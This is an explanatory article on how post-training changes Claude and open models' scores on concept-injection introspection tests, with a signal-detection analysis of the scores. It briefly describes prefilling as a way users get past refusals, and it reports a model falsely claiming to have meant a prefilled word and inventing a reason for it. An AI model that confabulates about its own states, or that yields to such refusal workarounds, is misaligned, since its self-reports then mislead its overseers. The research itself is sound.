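# How Post-Training Changes the Results of Introspection Tests on Language Models

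## How one model becomes several variants, and how concept injection tests introspection

Introspection tests check whether a language model can report accurately on what is happening inside its own network. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. If asked what it is thinking, it will usually answer, but the answer alone proves little. The model learned from text full of people describing their thoughts, so it can imitate such descriptions whether or not they match anything inside it. One way around this is to plant a known "thought" in the network and then ask the model whether it notices one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic first put online in 2025, did this with the company's Claude models and called the method concept injection.

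Lindsey gave the same test to several versions of the same Claude models. Versions with the same pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from text, could give different answers about their own internal states. Part of the score therefore seems to come from what happened after pretraining, so anyone reading such a score needs to know which version produced it and how that version was made.

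### From base model to production model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no settled character. It may follow a question with an answer, a second question or the rest of a forum page. All later training is called post-training, and it gives the model its assistant character, its refusals and its habitual ways of talking about itself.

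AI companies publish little about how they post-train their own products, so the individual stages are easiest to see in open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage. The institute pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a shorter run on long documents. Post-training came after this and had three stages.

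Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model learns to imitate example responses token by token, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary conversation. The model is trained to imitate all of them, so none shows it a response to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies that missing half. Each item consists of a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Write π for the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref for the probability that a frozen copy of the model, taken at the start of the stage, assigns to it. DPO then pushes up the quantity

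log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

which grows when the preferred response gains probability and also when the rejected one loses it. Olmo 3 Instruct went through about 260,000 such pairs.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can do the scoring when a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 105,000 prompts at this stage.

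This order is common but far from universal. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their training stages, including Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage after DPO. In the Olmo 3 family, SFT for the Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, and a third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. Models from different families can therefore have had quite different training by the time they finish DPO.

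A base model has not been trained as an assistant, but it has still been exposed to assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training.

### Production, helpful-only and other variants

The production model is the variant a company releases to users. Anthropic also makes helpful-only models for internal use. Lindsey describes them as sharing a base model with the production version but going through a different post-training pipeline, designed to minimise refusals and with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. A comparison between the two may therefore reflect differences in how much their training rewarded true statements, including statements about themselves, as well as differences in refusals.

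It is less clear where the helpful-only model branches off. In Lindsey's account, it branches off from the base model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 instead describes helpful-only snapshots as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed", which sounds more like the usual training process with parts left out. Neither description names a stage. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of its later Mythos 5.1.

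Researchers outside the companies can also make variants. Some fine-tune a finished model further, and others edit it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) took Google's open model Gemma 3 27B and removed its refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that mediates refusals, so that it refused less. A new product name does not always mean a new variant. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, those two products are the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable.

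### Activations and concept vectors

Concept injection changes a model's activations. When a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given text is an activation. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed from one conversation to the next, activations change with every input. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

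Many concepts correspond to directions in this space of activations. If a researcher adds the direction for bread to the residual stream, the model tends to write more about bread. Engineers had already used this technique, called activation steering, to change what models say, and Lindsey added the step of asking the model about the change to its activations.

### Injecting "bread"

The first step is to find the direction. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation at one layer, on the last token before the model's reply would begin. He did the same with 100 other words, among them desks, gondolas, laughter and vinegar, and took the mean. Subtracting that mean from the bread activation removes what all these requests have in common, such as the fact that a user has asked for information and a reply is due. The remainder is the concept vector for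 bread. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, who repeated the experiment on large open models, write it as

v = a_bread − a_baseline

where *a* stands for an activation. The subtraction is crude. Lindsey concedes that such a vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one, and because he records it at the moment when the model is about to talk about bread, some readiness to say the word may well come along with the concept.

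The second step is the injection. While the model processes a new and unrelated prompt, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

*h* is the activation the model would have had, *h′* is the altered one, and α is the injection strength. In a made-up example where activations have only three numbers, if *h* is (5, 4, 1), *v* is (1, 0, 2) and α is 2, then *h′* is (7, 4, 5). Every later layer computes with the altered numbers. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread over the depth of the model, always injecting a vector at the layer he had taken it from. An injection that is too weak may have no visible effect, and one that is too strong produces garbled text or a model that can talk only about the injected concept, such as bread. When he compared models, he used each one's best combination of layer and strength, which probably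 biases all the scores upward a little.

Injection strengths are not directly comparable across studies. Lederman and Mahowald used values from 3.5 to 6 on one model and from 3 to 11 on another. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) rescale the concept vector to length one and multiply it by the size of the activation they are altering, so α expresses the strength as a proportion of that size. A strength of 4 on their scale would be quite a different intervention from 4 in Lindsey's paper.

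The third step is to question the model. In the prompt, an interpretability researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that half the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word while the other half will be controls. A prewritten "Ok." serves as the model's acknowledgement. The researcher then announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" If so, the model should say what the thought is about. Injection starts just before the line that announces the trial and continues through every token of the answer. Control trials use the same wording without injection.

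### Grading the answer

Lindsey used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade the answers. An answer passes if it is coherent and says yes before identifying the right concept. A model fails if it denies noticing anything, mentions its usual thoughts about bread and then corrects itself, since it could have worked out the concept from its own words. A model also fails if it replies that it has no thoughts or mental states and so cannot detect any. That rule is reasonable for a test of what a model reports, but it gives a trained habit of denying inner states the same score as a failure to notice.

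To pass in this sense, a model must both detect the injected thought, by reporting that there is one, and identify it, by naming it. Macar and colleagues score detection and identification separately, and their definitions can be used for the studies in general. Suppose a researcher runs 100 injection trials and 100 control trials on a model. The model reports an injected thought on 30 of the injection trials and names the right concept on 12 of those 30. It also reports an injected thought on 5 of the control trials.

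| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | P(says yes, given an injection) | 30% |
| False positive rate | P(says yes, given no injection) | 5% |
| Introspection rate | P(says yes and names the concept, given an injection) | 12% |

A false positive is a yes on a trial where no concept was injected. Macar and colleagues credit a model with introspective awareness only if its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate. They also measure forced identification, in which they write the beginning of the answer, up to "The thought is about", and let the model finish. The model then only has to name the concept, without deciding whether to say yes. They find naming less surprising than detection, since adding a bread direction to the network could be expected to produce the word "bread". To say yes on the right trials, a model has to register that its internal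 state does not fit the rest of the context.

Studies also differ in which answers they count. Lindsey counts incoherent answers as failures, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude them before computing a detection rate. Their rule would give a higher rate for the same answers, especially at injection strengths that garble much of the output. Zou and colleagues don't use a grader. They inject a concept at one of ten marked positions in the prompt, or at none, and read the model's choice among the eleven possible answers from the scores it assigns to its first output token.

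### What would count as introspection

Lindsey speaks of introspective awareness when a model can describe some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence runs inside the network and does not pass through text the model has already written.
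- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has internally registered the fact that it is in that state, and is not just turning an urge to say "bread" into the word.

The procedure addresses the first three fairly directly. The researcher knows which concept was injected, can compare injection trials with controls, and accepts a "yes" only if it comes no later than the concept's name. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not directly demonstrate the fourth. His indirect evidence rests on the form of the question. A tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce the word "yes", so some further step must connect the two. Other researchers dispute how significant that step is.

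A related idea from philosophy is privileged access. A language model would have privileged access if it could learn something about itself that an outside observer could not learn as well from the same evidence. The standard human example is hunger, which a person can feel but everyone else has to infer from behaviour or measurements.

Some definitions of introspection don't require this. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with a counterexample in which someone takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone in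 the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use a different standard from Song and colleagues. Their observer sees only the model's input and output texts, and must be unable to recover from them what the model can get from its internal states. The two standards can give different results for a state that could be measured inside the network with little compute, because Song and colleagues would let the third party take that measurement. Concept injection uses the same prompt in trials with and without an injection, so someone who reads only the prompt cannot tell them apart. Studies of self-prediction, in which a model forecasts its own responses, need a different control,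 because anyone can learn from the model's past responses. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, therefore train a second model on the first one's behaviour and test which of the two predicts the first one better.

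## What Anthropic found in production, helpful-only and base versions of Claude

Lindsey ran the injection test on nine production models, listed here from oldest to newest: Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The number marks the generation, and within a generation Haiku is the smallest model and Opus the largest. The list also runs roughly from least to most capable, though Opus 3 is better than the 3.5 models in some areas. Lindsey also tested helpful-only versions and some base models.

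Opus 4 could do better than Opus 3 because it is more capable, or because post-training gave Opus 3 a character that is less willing to talk about inner states. Anthropic tested helpful-only versions to help distinguish these explanations. A helpful-only model shares its pretraining with its production counterpart, so pretraining cannot explain a gap between the two.

### Finding each model's best setting

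For each model, Lindsey ran 50 trials at every combination of layer and injection strength. Each trial used a concept drawn at random from a list of 50 words, such as dust, origami, secrecy and bread. He limited answers to 100 tokens and sampled them at temperature 1, which means the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeating a trial can give a different result.

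Opus 4.1 performed best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Other models also tended to peak in the second half, though not always as sharply. Using the same layer for every model would have put some at a disadvantage, so it made sense to compare each model at its best setting.

Choosing the best setting can inflate the success rate considerably, though, because some settings do well by luck. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of trials whatever the setting, and a researcher tries four strengths at each of ten layers, with 50 trials per setting. The chance that at least one of those 40 settings shows four or more successes, a rate of at least 8%, is about one half. Subtracting the false positive rate does not remove this inflation, because the control trials involve no injection and so have no setting to choose. This kind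 of noise could easily produce a difference of a few points between two variants, but a difference between 20% and 0% is harder to explain this way.

### Results by variant

Lindsey shows most of the rates for individual variants as bars in a chart and gives only a few in the text. He also reports a net score, which is the rate of correct identification on injection trials minus the false positive rate.

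| Variant | Says yes on control trials | Says yes and names the concept on injection trials | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Opus 4 and 4.1 | 0 in 100 | About 20% | Highest of all |
| Other production models | 0 in 100 | Lower; some succeed at times | Lower, with no strong link to ability |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 | Less often than they succeed | Significantly above their false positive rate | Above zero |
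| Other helpful-only models | High in some of them | No significant margin reported | No clear success reported |
| Base models | Fairly high | No higher than their false positive rate | None above zero |

The zeros in the first two rows need some care, because 100 trials are not many. If a model's true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in 100 independent control trials is

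(1 − p)^100

A model with a true rate of 1% would have a clean record about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% just under 5% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the result therefore rules out rates above roughly 3% but provides little evidence about lower ones.

The 20% for Opus 4 and 4.1 is also approximate. It corresponds to 10 successes in 50 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 33%, without adjusting for having picked the best setting. Even 11% is well above 3%. Guessing cannot explain the result, because a success also requires identifying the right concept. A model that said yes at random on 3% of trials and then picked randomly from the 50 words would succeed on about 0.06% of trials, and the models did not even have the list.

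### How Opus 4.1 fails, and what an injection does to it

Opus 4.1 still fails on about four trials in five. At low strengths it usually reports detecting nothing, possibly because the injection was too weak. But it also fails to report some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others, and Lindsey regards those as more genuine failures.

Some denials still mention the injected concept. With the vector for "ocean" added, a model denied having an injected thought and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The test counts this as a failure. Lindsey leaves open whether the model had detected the injection but something else, such as a tendency to refuse, kept it from saying so. If such suppression is common, post-training could lower a model's score without changing the detection mechanism.

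At high injection strengths, the concept dominates the model's answer. When "dust" was injected, the model remarked on an almost insignificant speck of dust as if it could see one, and when "vegetables" was injected, it said that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". When the concept is injected in later layers, the model tends to report it at the wrong time. In one such answer, which also doesn't count as a success, the model denied having an injected thought, began to describe its typical state, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence and only then changed its mind.

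Another possible explanation for the successes is that injecting any concept makes the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were about the world (such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment) and half were about the model (such as whether it gets tired). The injections did not make yes more frequent. This is good evidence against that explanation for Opus 4.1, but it doesn't carry over to the helpful-only models, which he didn't check. The check would have been more informative on those models, some of which say yes far more readily.

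A model inclined to talk about bread might also say yes because the prompt then invites it to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so Opus 4.1 could bring up bread after either answer. It still succeeded on nine of 50 trials (18%), about the same as before.

The content of the injection matters. Lindsey built 50 vectors in each of five categories (famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs). Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Vectors with no intended meaning worked less well. The model reported nothing for random directions until Lindsey made them as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported something on only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors did about as well as ordinary ones at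 strength 4.

The words the model named for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, although its report that something had been injected may still have been genuine. Lederman and Mahowald later found something similar in large open models, which could detect an anomaly but not reliably identify it.

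All these results depend on how the question is asked. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two answers hinted at the right concept. The 20% came without any injection, from the same production model that never claimed an injected thought on the standard control trials. The two rates don't contradict each other, because a claim of something unusual is vaguer and easier to make than a claim of an injected thought. But the lack of false claims on control trials evidently applies only to this model answering the standard question.

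The ranking of models also depends on the question's wording. When Lindsey simply asked what the model was thinking about, or what was going on in its mind, Sonnet 4 joined Opus 4 and 4.1 in naming the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. These questions are easier because a model only has to be inclined to mention the concept to answer them correctly.

### Why helpful-only models can look better and worse

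On control trials, where no concept was injected, the production version of Opus 4 reported no injected thoughts, but the helpful-only version did. It most often named "apple" and "elephant", and in other samples it named umbrellas, a carousel, water and the colour blue. Lederman and Mahowald found that open models asked to name an injected concept also tend to make up common, concrete words. The difference in false positives between the two versions of Opus 4 must have arisen after pretraining, and it is the clearest evidence about variants in Anthropic's paper.

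Lindsey's summary gives a more favourable impression of the helpful-only models than his detailed results do. He writes that some older production models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals do better. He concludes that post-training strategies differ in how effectively they elicit an underlying ability. In the detailed results, some helpful-only models have high false positive rates, and only Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 have a significant margin over false positives.

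These statements are compatible, partly because the summary is about "some older" models and the three successful helpful-only models are all older. The rest of the explanation is how training that discourages refusals affects the answers.

A production model that responds to the question by saying it is an AI and has no thoughts to detect will fail every injection trial, whatever is going on inside it, and have no false positives. A variant trained not to decline will answer the question. If its activations contain something that distinguishes an injection from normal processing and can influence its answer, it will correctly report some injections and name the right word, so it can score higher than the production model. Lindsey seems to have this explanation in mind for the older models.

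The same change makes a model more likely to say yes when nothing is there. The weaker emphasis on honesty may also make it more willing to make unsupported claims. The production version of Opus 4 already takes part in the exercise and answers correctly a fifth of the time, so there was less reluctance to remove. It had no false positives, but the helpful-only version did.

So the same kind of training could help Opus 3 and hurt Opus 4 on the same test. This explanation is a reconstruction that fits the reported results, but none of the experiments separates the effect of refusals from the other differences between the two training pipelines. By using the word "elicited", Lindsey assumes that the production model already had the ability and that refusal training had hidden it. The helpful-only training could also have improved or worsened how well the network registers an injection, and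 the scores would look much the same.

### Base models

The base models did worst. They generally had fairly high false positive rates, and none had a net score above zero. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the same conclusion from tests on other models.

The high false positive rates are not very surprising. A base model processes the prompt as the beginning of a document about an experiment on an AI's mind, and nothing ties the word "you" in the question to the network processing it. Either answer would be a reasonable continuation, and "yes" makes for a more interesting story.

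Even so, a net score of zero or less is weaker evidence than it seems that a model cannot detect injections. A success requires the right concept, but a false positive requires only a yes, so a model that often says yes can score zero or less even if the injections affect its answers. The result shows that base models do not pass this test in this format, but it doesn't show whether pretraining had already built a mechanism that could tell injections from normal processing.

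In an interview for Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey said the interesting thing was that the ability "emerged without training". He must have meant training for this particular task, which is consistent with his conclusion about post-training. The models' training had not included injected concepts, so the ability to report one must have come from something that developed for another purpose. Post-training could have produced the ability, or made it visible, without anybody intending it.

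### Telling a thought from a text

The other three experiments do not require the model to say whether it has detected an injected thought. This makes them useful for comparing variants, because a model that denies having thoughts or says yes to everything may behave quite differently when the question changes.

One experiment tests whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they are reading. Lindsey gives the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and adds the vector for an unrelated word to the activations over that sentence. In one version of the prompt he asks what word the model thinks about when it reads the sentence, and in another he asks it to repeat the sentence. A model passes if it gives a word related to the injected concept in the first version and copies the sentence exactly in the second.

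To score the word, Claude Sonnet 4 compares it with a list of ten words, one of which is the injected concept, and picks the closest. A random answer would be right 10% of the time. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, and again used each model's best layer and strength. Every model he included scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest. Opus 4.1's best layer was the same as in the detection test.

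So the older production models, which rarely or never passed the detection test, could use an injected concept in an answer and distinguish it from the text they were given. Lindsey does not find this particularly surprising. The result gives only limited support to the view that their low detection scores come at least partly from how they answer the detection question. Naming a concept is easier than noticing an injection, so the models that fail the detection test could still lack the ability to notice one.

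Lindsey left the helpful-only versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 out of this experiment because they did not follow the response format. He instructed the models to "Answer immediately" and allowed at most five tokens for the word. A model that began by commenting on the exercise would probably have run out of tokens before naming anything. Its score would then have measured how well it follows instructions, so there was little point in reporting it.

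Leaving them out was reasonable, but it removes one of the most useful comparisons. Production Opus 4 was one of the two best models, while its helpful-only version reported imaginary thoughts on control trials. If the helpful-only version had distinguished injected concepts from text as well as the production model did, its false positives would seem to come from being too willing to make claims. If it had failed, they might have suggested a deeper problem.

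The omission also shows how much this score depends on following a format, which models learn to do largely through post-training. Format mattered for the production models too, since Lindsey found in informal trials that removing "Answer immediately" substantially reduced the performance of the Opus models. He regards the experiment as proof that the ability exists in some conditions, but makes no claim about how general it is.

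### Disowning words that someone else wrote

Users can write part of Claude's side of a conversation, which is called prefilling. People sometimes use it to get around refusals, since an assistant that seems to have already agreed may keep agreeing. Anthropic trains its models to resist this, so they are fairly good at spotting words that are out of character.

As before, Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but this time he filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically say it was an accident. They could work that out by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence, or by checking what their own activations had predicted before the word appeared.

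To find out which, he injected the concept for the prefilled word into the activations over the sentence, before the word appeared. The text stayed the same, so a model relying only on the text should have kept apologising. Opus 4.1 apologised less often and claimed to have meant the word, sometimes inventing a reason for it. He also injected a random concept as a control, to test whether any injection would have this effect. Injecting the right concept after the prefilled word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model seems to check the word against something it computed earlier.

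This worked best in a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. The layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Lindsey infers that more than one mechanism supports the abilities he calls introspective. In a comparison of variants, post-training could therefore have strengthened one mechanism without changing another.

Opus 4 and 4.1 again showed the largest effect, and many other models showed some. The measure is the largest fall in the apology rate relative to whichever control had the lower rate, so it depends on how often a model apologises to begin with. A variant that disowns the prefilled word on 90% of control trials can fall by up to 90 points, while one that does so on 20% can fall by at most 20, even if both consult their earlier activations equally well. Anthropic trains its models to resist prefilling, so variants with different post-training could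 easily have different apology rates on control trials. Lindsey suggests that the checking mechanism itself may be especially useful to post-trained models for the same reason. In the text, he draws no separate conclusion about the helpful-only versions, and the design would make one difficult to draw.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

The last experiment does not involve the model's opinion of itself at all. Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. In a comparison prompt he told it not to think about the word. The written sentence was the same in both cases. He then measured how far the activations *h* on that sentence pointed in the direction of the concept vector *v* for the word, using cosine similarity:

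cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. He used the concept vectors of unrelated words as a baseline.

Every model represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Most represented it above the baseline even when told not to. The difference between the two conditions was nearly the same when the models were instead promised a reward for thinking about the word or threatened with punishment for it. The difference was much smaller or absent when the word merely appeared in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I often think about" it or "I don't often think about" it.

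Here there were few signs of the pattern from the detection test. The basic result held in all the models Lindsey tested, and the older ones typically had a larger gap between "think" and "don't think". The generations differed mainly in the final layers. In Opus 4.1 and other recent models, the word's representation faded to baseline before the output, while in all the Claude 3 models it was still present at the last layer, as if the model were about to output the word.

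This experiment does not score the model's answers, so a habit of denying mental states or of saying yes cannot affect the result. But it measures something much easier than reporting on internal states, so it does not establish that models differ less internally than their answers suggest. The word is in the prompt, and a network that carries it forward while writing will show some of the effect. Lindsey notes that the effect may not require introspective awareness as he defines it. The experiment provides evidence about control over activations, which a model could have without being able to report anything about them.

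### What the comparison cannot separate

The most important weakness here, which Lindsey himself states, is that the set of models is not well controlled. Opus 4 differs from Haiku 3 in size, pretraining data, post-training and probably much else, so a difference in their scores has no single obvious cause. He adds that it is unclear whether the gaps among post-trained models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

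A production model and its helpful-only version share the same pretraining but differ in their entire post-training. A base model and a finished one differ even more. These results show that post-training affects the score, and that in Opus 4 it strongly affects false positives, but not which part of post-training is responsible.

Lindsey lists further limits. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and the results may depend heavily on the wording. Injection also puts a model into a condition that doesn't occur in training or ordinary use. He suggests that giving every model a small amount of explicit training in introspection might remove differences caused by quirks of post-training. This would compare the models' abilities more fairly, but it would no longer test an untrained ability.

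In a LessWrong forum discussion of Lindsey's paper, an Anthropic employee who had commented on early drafts called the work the best attempt of its kind so far, but still worried about confounders and "boring" explanations. Another reader asked for a repeat with Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the experiments.

Outsiders can do little to settle this for Claude, because injection requires access to a model's activations. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such experiments and repeated several of them on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and notes that researchers outside the leading companies cannot directly assess the models most likely to be capable of introspection. He thinks it is now up to researchers with access to those models to show that they differ from open models, where other factors can explain much of what looks like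 introspection. Outsiders have even less access to the helpful-only models, which they cannot even question.

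## How a model's readiness to say yes changes its introspection score

On control trials, the production version of Opus 4 never reported an injected thought, while its helpful-only version sometimes did. The helpful-only version may be worse at telling an injection from normal processing, or it may be just as good at this but need less evidence before it says yes. Anthropic's scores cannot separate these explanations, because they combine how well a model tells injection trials from control trials with how readily it says yes.

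The same problem arises with people. Two doctors who read X-rays equally well will report different numbers of tumours if one mentions every faint shadow and the other mentions only obvious ones. Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to measure how well someone can detect something separately from how readily they say yes.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

The theory assumes that the model's internal evidence for an injection on each trial can be expressed as a single number. On control trials, this number follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On injection trials, the curve has the same shape but is centered on d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which is the model's sensitivity. The model says yes whenever the number exceeds its response threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the model miss more injections.

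Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but the two rates are enough to calculate the sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A model that says yes at the same rate on both kinds of trial has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. The threshold is −z(false positive rate).

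Suppose two hypothetical variants of one base model both have a d′ of 1.5. The strict variant has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the lenient one has a rate of 20%.

| | Strict variant | Lenient variant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Response threshold | 3.09 | 0.84 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 5.6% | 74.5% |

The lenient variant detects 13 times as many injections, although its evidence is no better. Post-training would seem to have given it a new ability if we looked only at the detection rates, or to have made it unreliable if we looked only at the false positive rates. Comparing a production model with a version that refuses less therefore requires both rates, whether Anthropic retrained that version or a researcher removed its refusal direction.

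d′ has no finite value when the measured false-positive rate is zero, because z(0%) is minus infinity. Opus 4.1 named the right concept on about 20% of injection trials, so it must have detected the injection on at least that many. Its 0 false positives in 100 control trials are compatible with a true rate of 3%, which would give a d′ of at least 1.0, or of 0.1%, which would give at least 2.2. A hundred control trials are therefore enough to show that the model has some sensitivity, but too few to estimate how much.

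d′ also assumes that the evidence follows bell curves, and concept injection may well violate that assumption. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 misses some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a fifth of the concepts produce overwhelming evidence and the rest produce none. A variant with 0.1% false positives would then detect about 20% of injections and have a d′ of 2.25. With 20% false positives, it would detect 36% and have a d′ of only 0.48, even though the evidence is identical. A single d′ is better than a single rate, but measuring each variant at several thresholds would be better still, for example by using the probability it gives to "yes" instead of only its final answer.

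### How the net score treats a lenient variant

Lindsey's net score subtracts the false positive rate from the rate of correct identification. This does not properly correct for a model's readiness to say yes, because a false positive requires only a yes, but a correct identification also requires the right concept.

A lenient variant therefore gets no credit for the injections it detects but misidentifies, while every false positive counts fully against it. If the two invented variants name the right concept on 20% of the injections they detect, the strict one has a net score of 1.0 percentage points and the lenient one has −5.1. If they name it on 50%, the strict one scores 2.7 and the lenient one 17.2. The order reverses at about 29%, so which variant appears more introspective depends on how well they name concepts, even though they are equally good at detecting injections.

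Real models fall on both sides of that figure. At the layer where Lederman and Mahowald found the most detections in Llama 3.1 405B, the model reported 31.7% of injections and named the right concept for 12.9%, or about two fifths of those it reported. Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections at its best layer for detection. It named the right concept for no more than 13.9% of injections at any layer, so at its best detection layer it correctly identified at most about a quarter of those it reported.

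Zero is also the wrong baseline for a net score. A model with no sensitivity that says yes on 20% of all trials and names words at random would score close to −20. One fix is to assign a concept to each control trial and count a false positive only if the model names that concept, so that the same rule applies to both kinds of trial. *Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) reports this stricter false-positive rate alongside the ordinary one. Using the stricter rate removes the double penalty, but the net score still depends on the threshold.

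### What the grader counts as a failure

Post-training also affects the score through the grading instructions. An answer counts as a success only if it passes two of the questions that Lindsey had Claude Sonnet 4 judge: whether the answer is coherent, and whether it says yes before identifying the concept. Under the instructions for the coherence question, an answer fails if it "denies having thoughts or mental states or the ability to introspect".

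A grader following the instructions literally would fail some models that answer correctly, as well as those that decline to answer. For example, a model might reply, "I don't have thoughts the way people do, but yes, I notice something about bread." This reports the injection and names the concept, but the grader would fail it for the disclaimer in the first half of the sentence. On a control trial, a disclaimer doesn't lower the score. A variant whose post-training taught it to disclaim mental states will therefore look like one with a very high threshold for saying yes, even if it would have answered a differently worded question correctly.

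Lederman and Mahowald's grader puts such denials in their own category, so they can at least be counted. But the two researchers still include the denials when they calculate the detection rate, which lowers the rate for a model that habitually denies having thoughts. They are more generous in other ways, leaving out garbled answers and telling the grader to be very lenient about the concept, so that "weather" would count for an injection of "lightning".

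*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) used stricter rules and reports no successes in 400 injection trials on the same model in which Lederman and Mahowald had found many detections. To count as a success, an answer had to say yes and name the concept before the text gave it away, and it had to stay coherent throughout. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, while strong ones produced the concept in a stream of repeated words. Lederman and Mahowald would have excluded those garbled answers instead of counting them as failures.

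The scoring is only part of the difference. The replication tested only two concepts, used a compressed copy of the model, and injected the concepts later in the network than where Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate peaked. The post's author suspects that Lindsey's result depends on Anthropic's particular post-training. That may be right, but the 400 failures are weak evidence for it because so many other things differed.

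### Does injection push every answer towards yes?

The examples so far have assumed that an injection only adds evidence. It might also disturb the model in a way that makes it more likely to say yes to any question. The detection rate would then exceed the false positive rate, making d′ positive, even if the model had detected nothing. Control trials cannot reveal this effect because they contain no injection.

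Lindsey also asked 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and found no such effect. He describes this check as part of his analysis of Opus 4.1, but Hahami, Sinha and Jain take it to cover Opus 4 as well in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026). Either way, the check did not cover the older production models, the helpful-only versions or the base models.

There is also a weakness in counting answers. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. If only yes and no are in play, the gap between their logits fixes the probability of yes:

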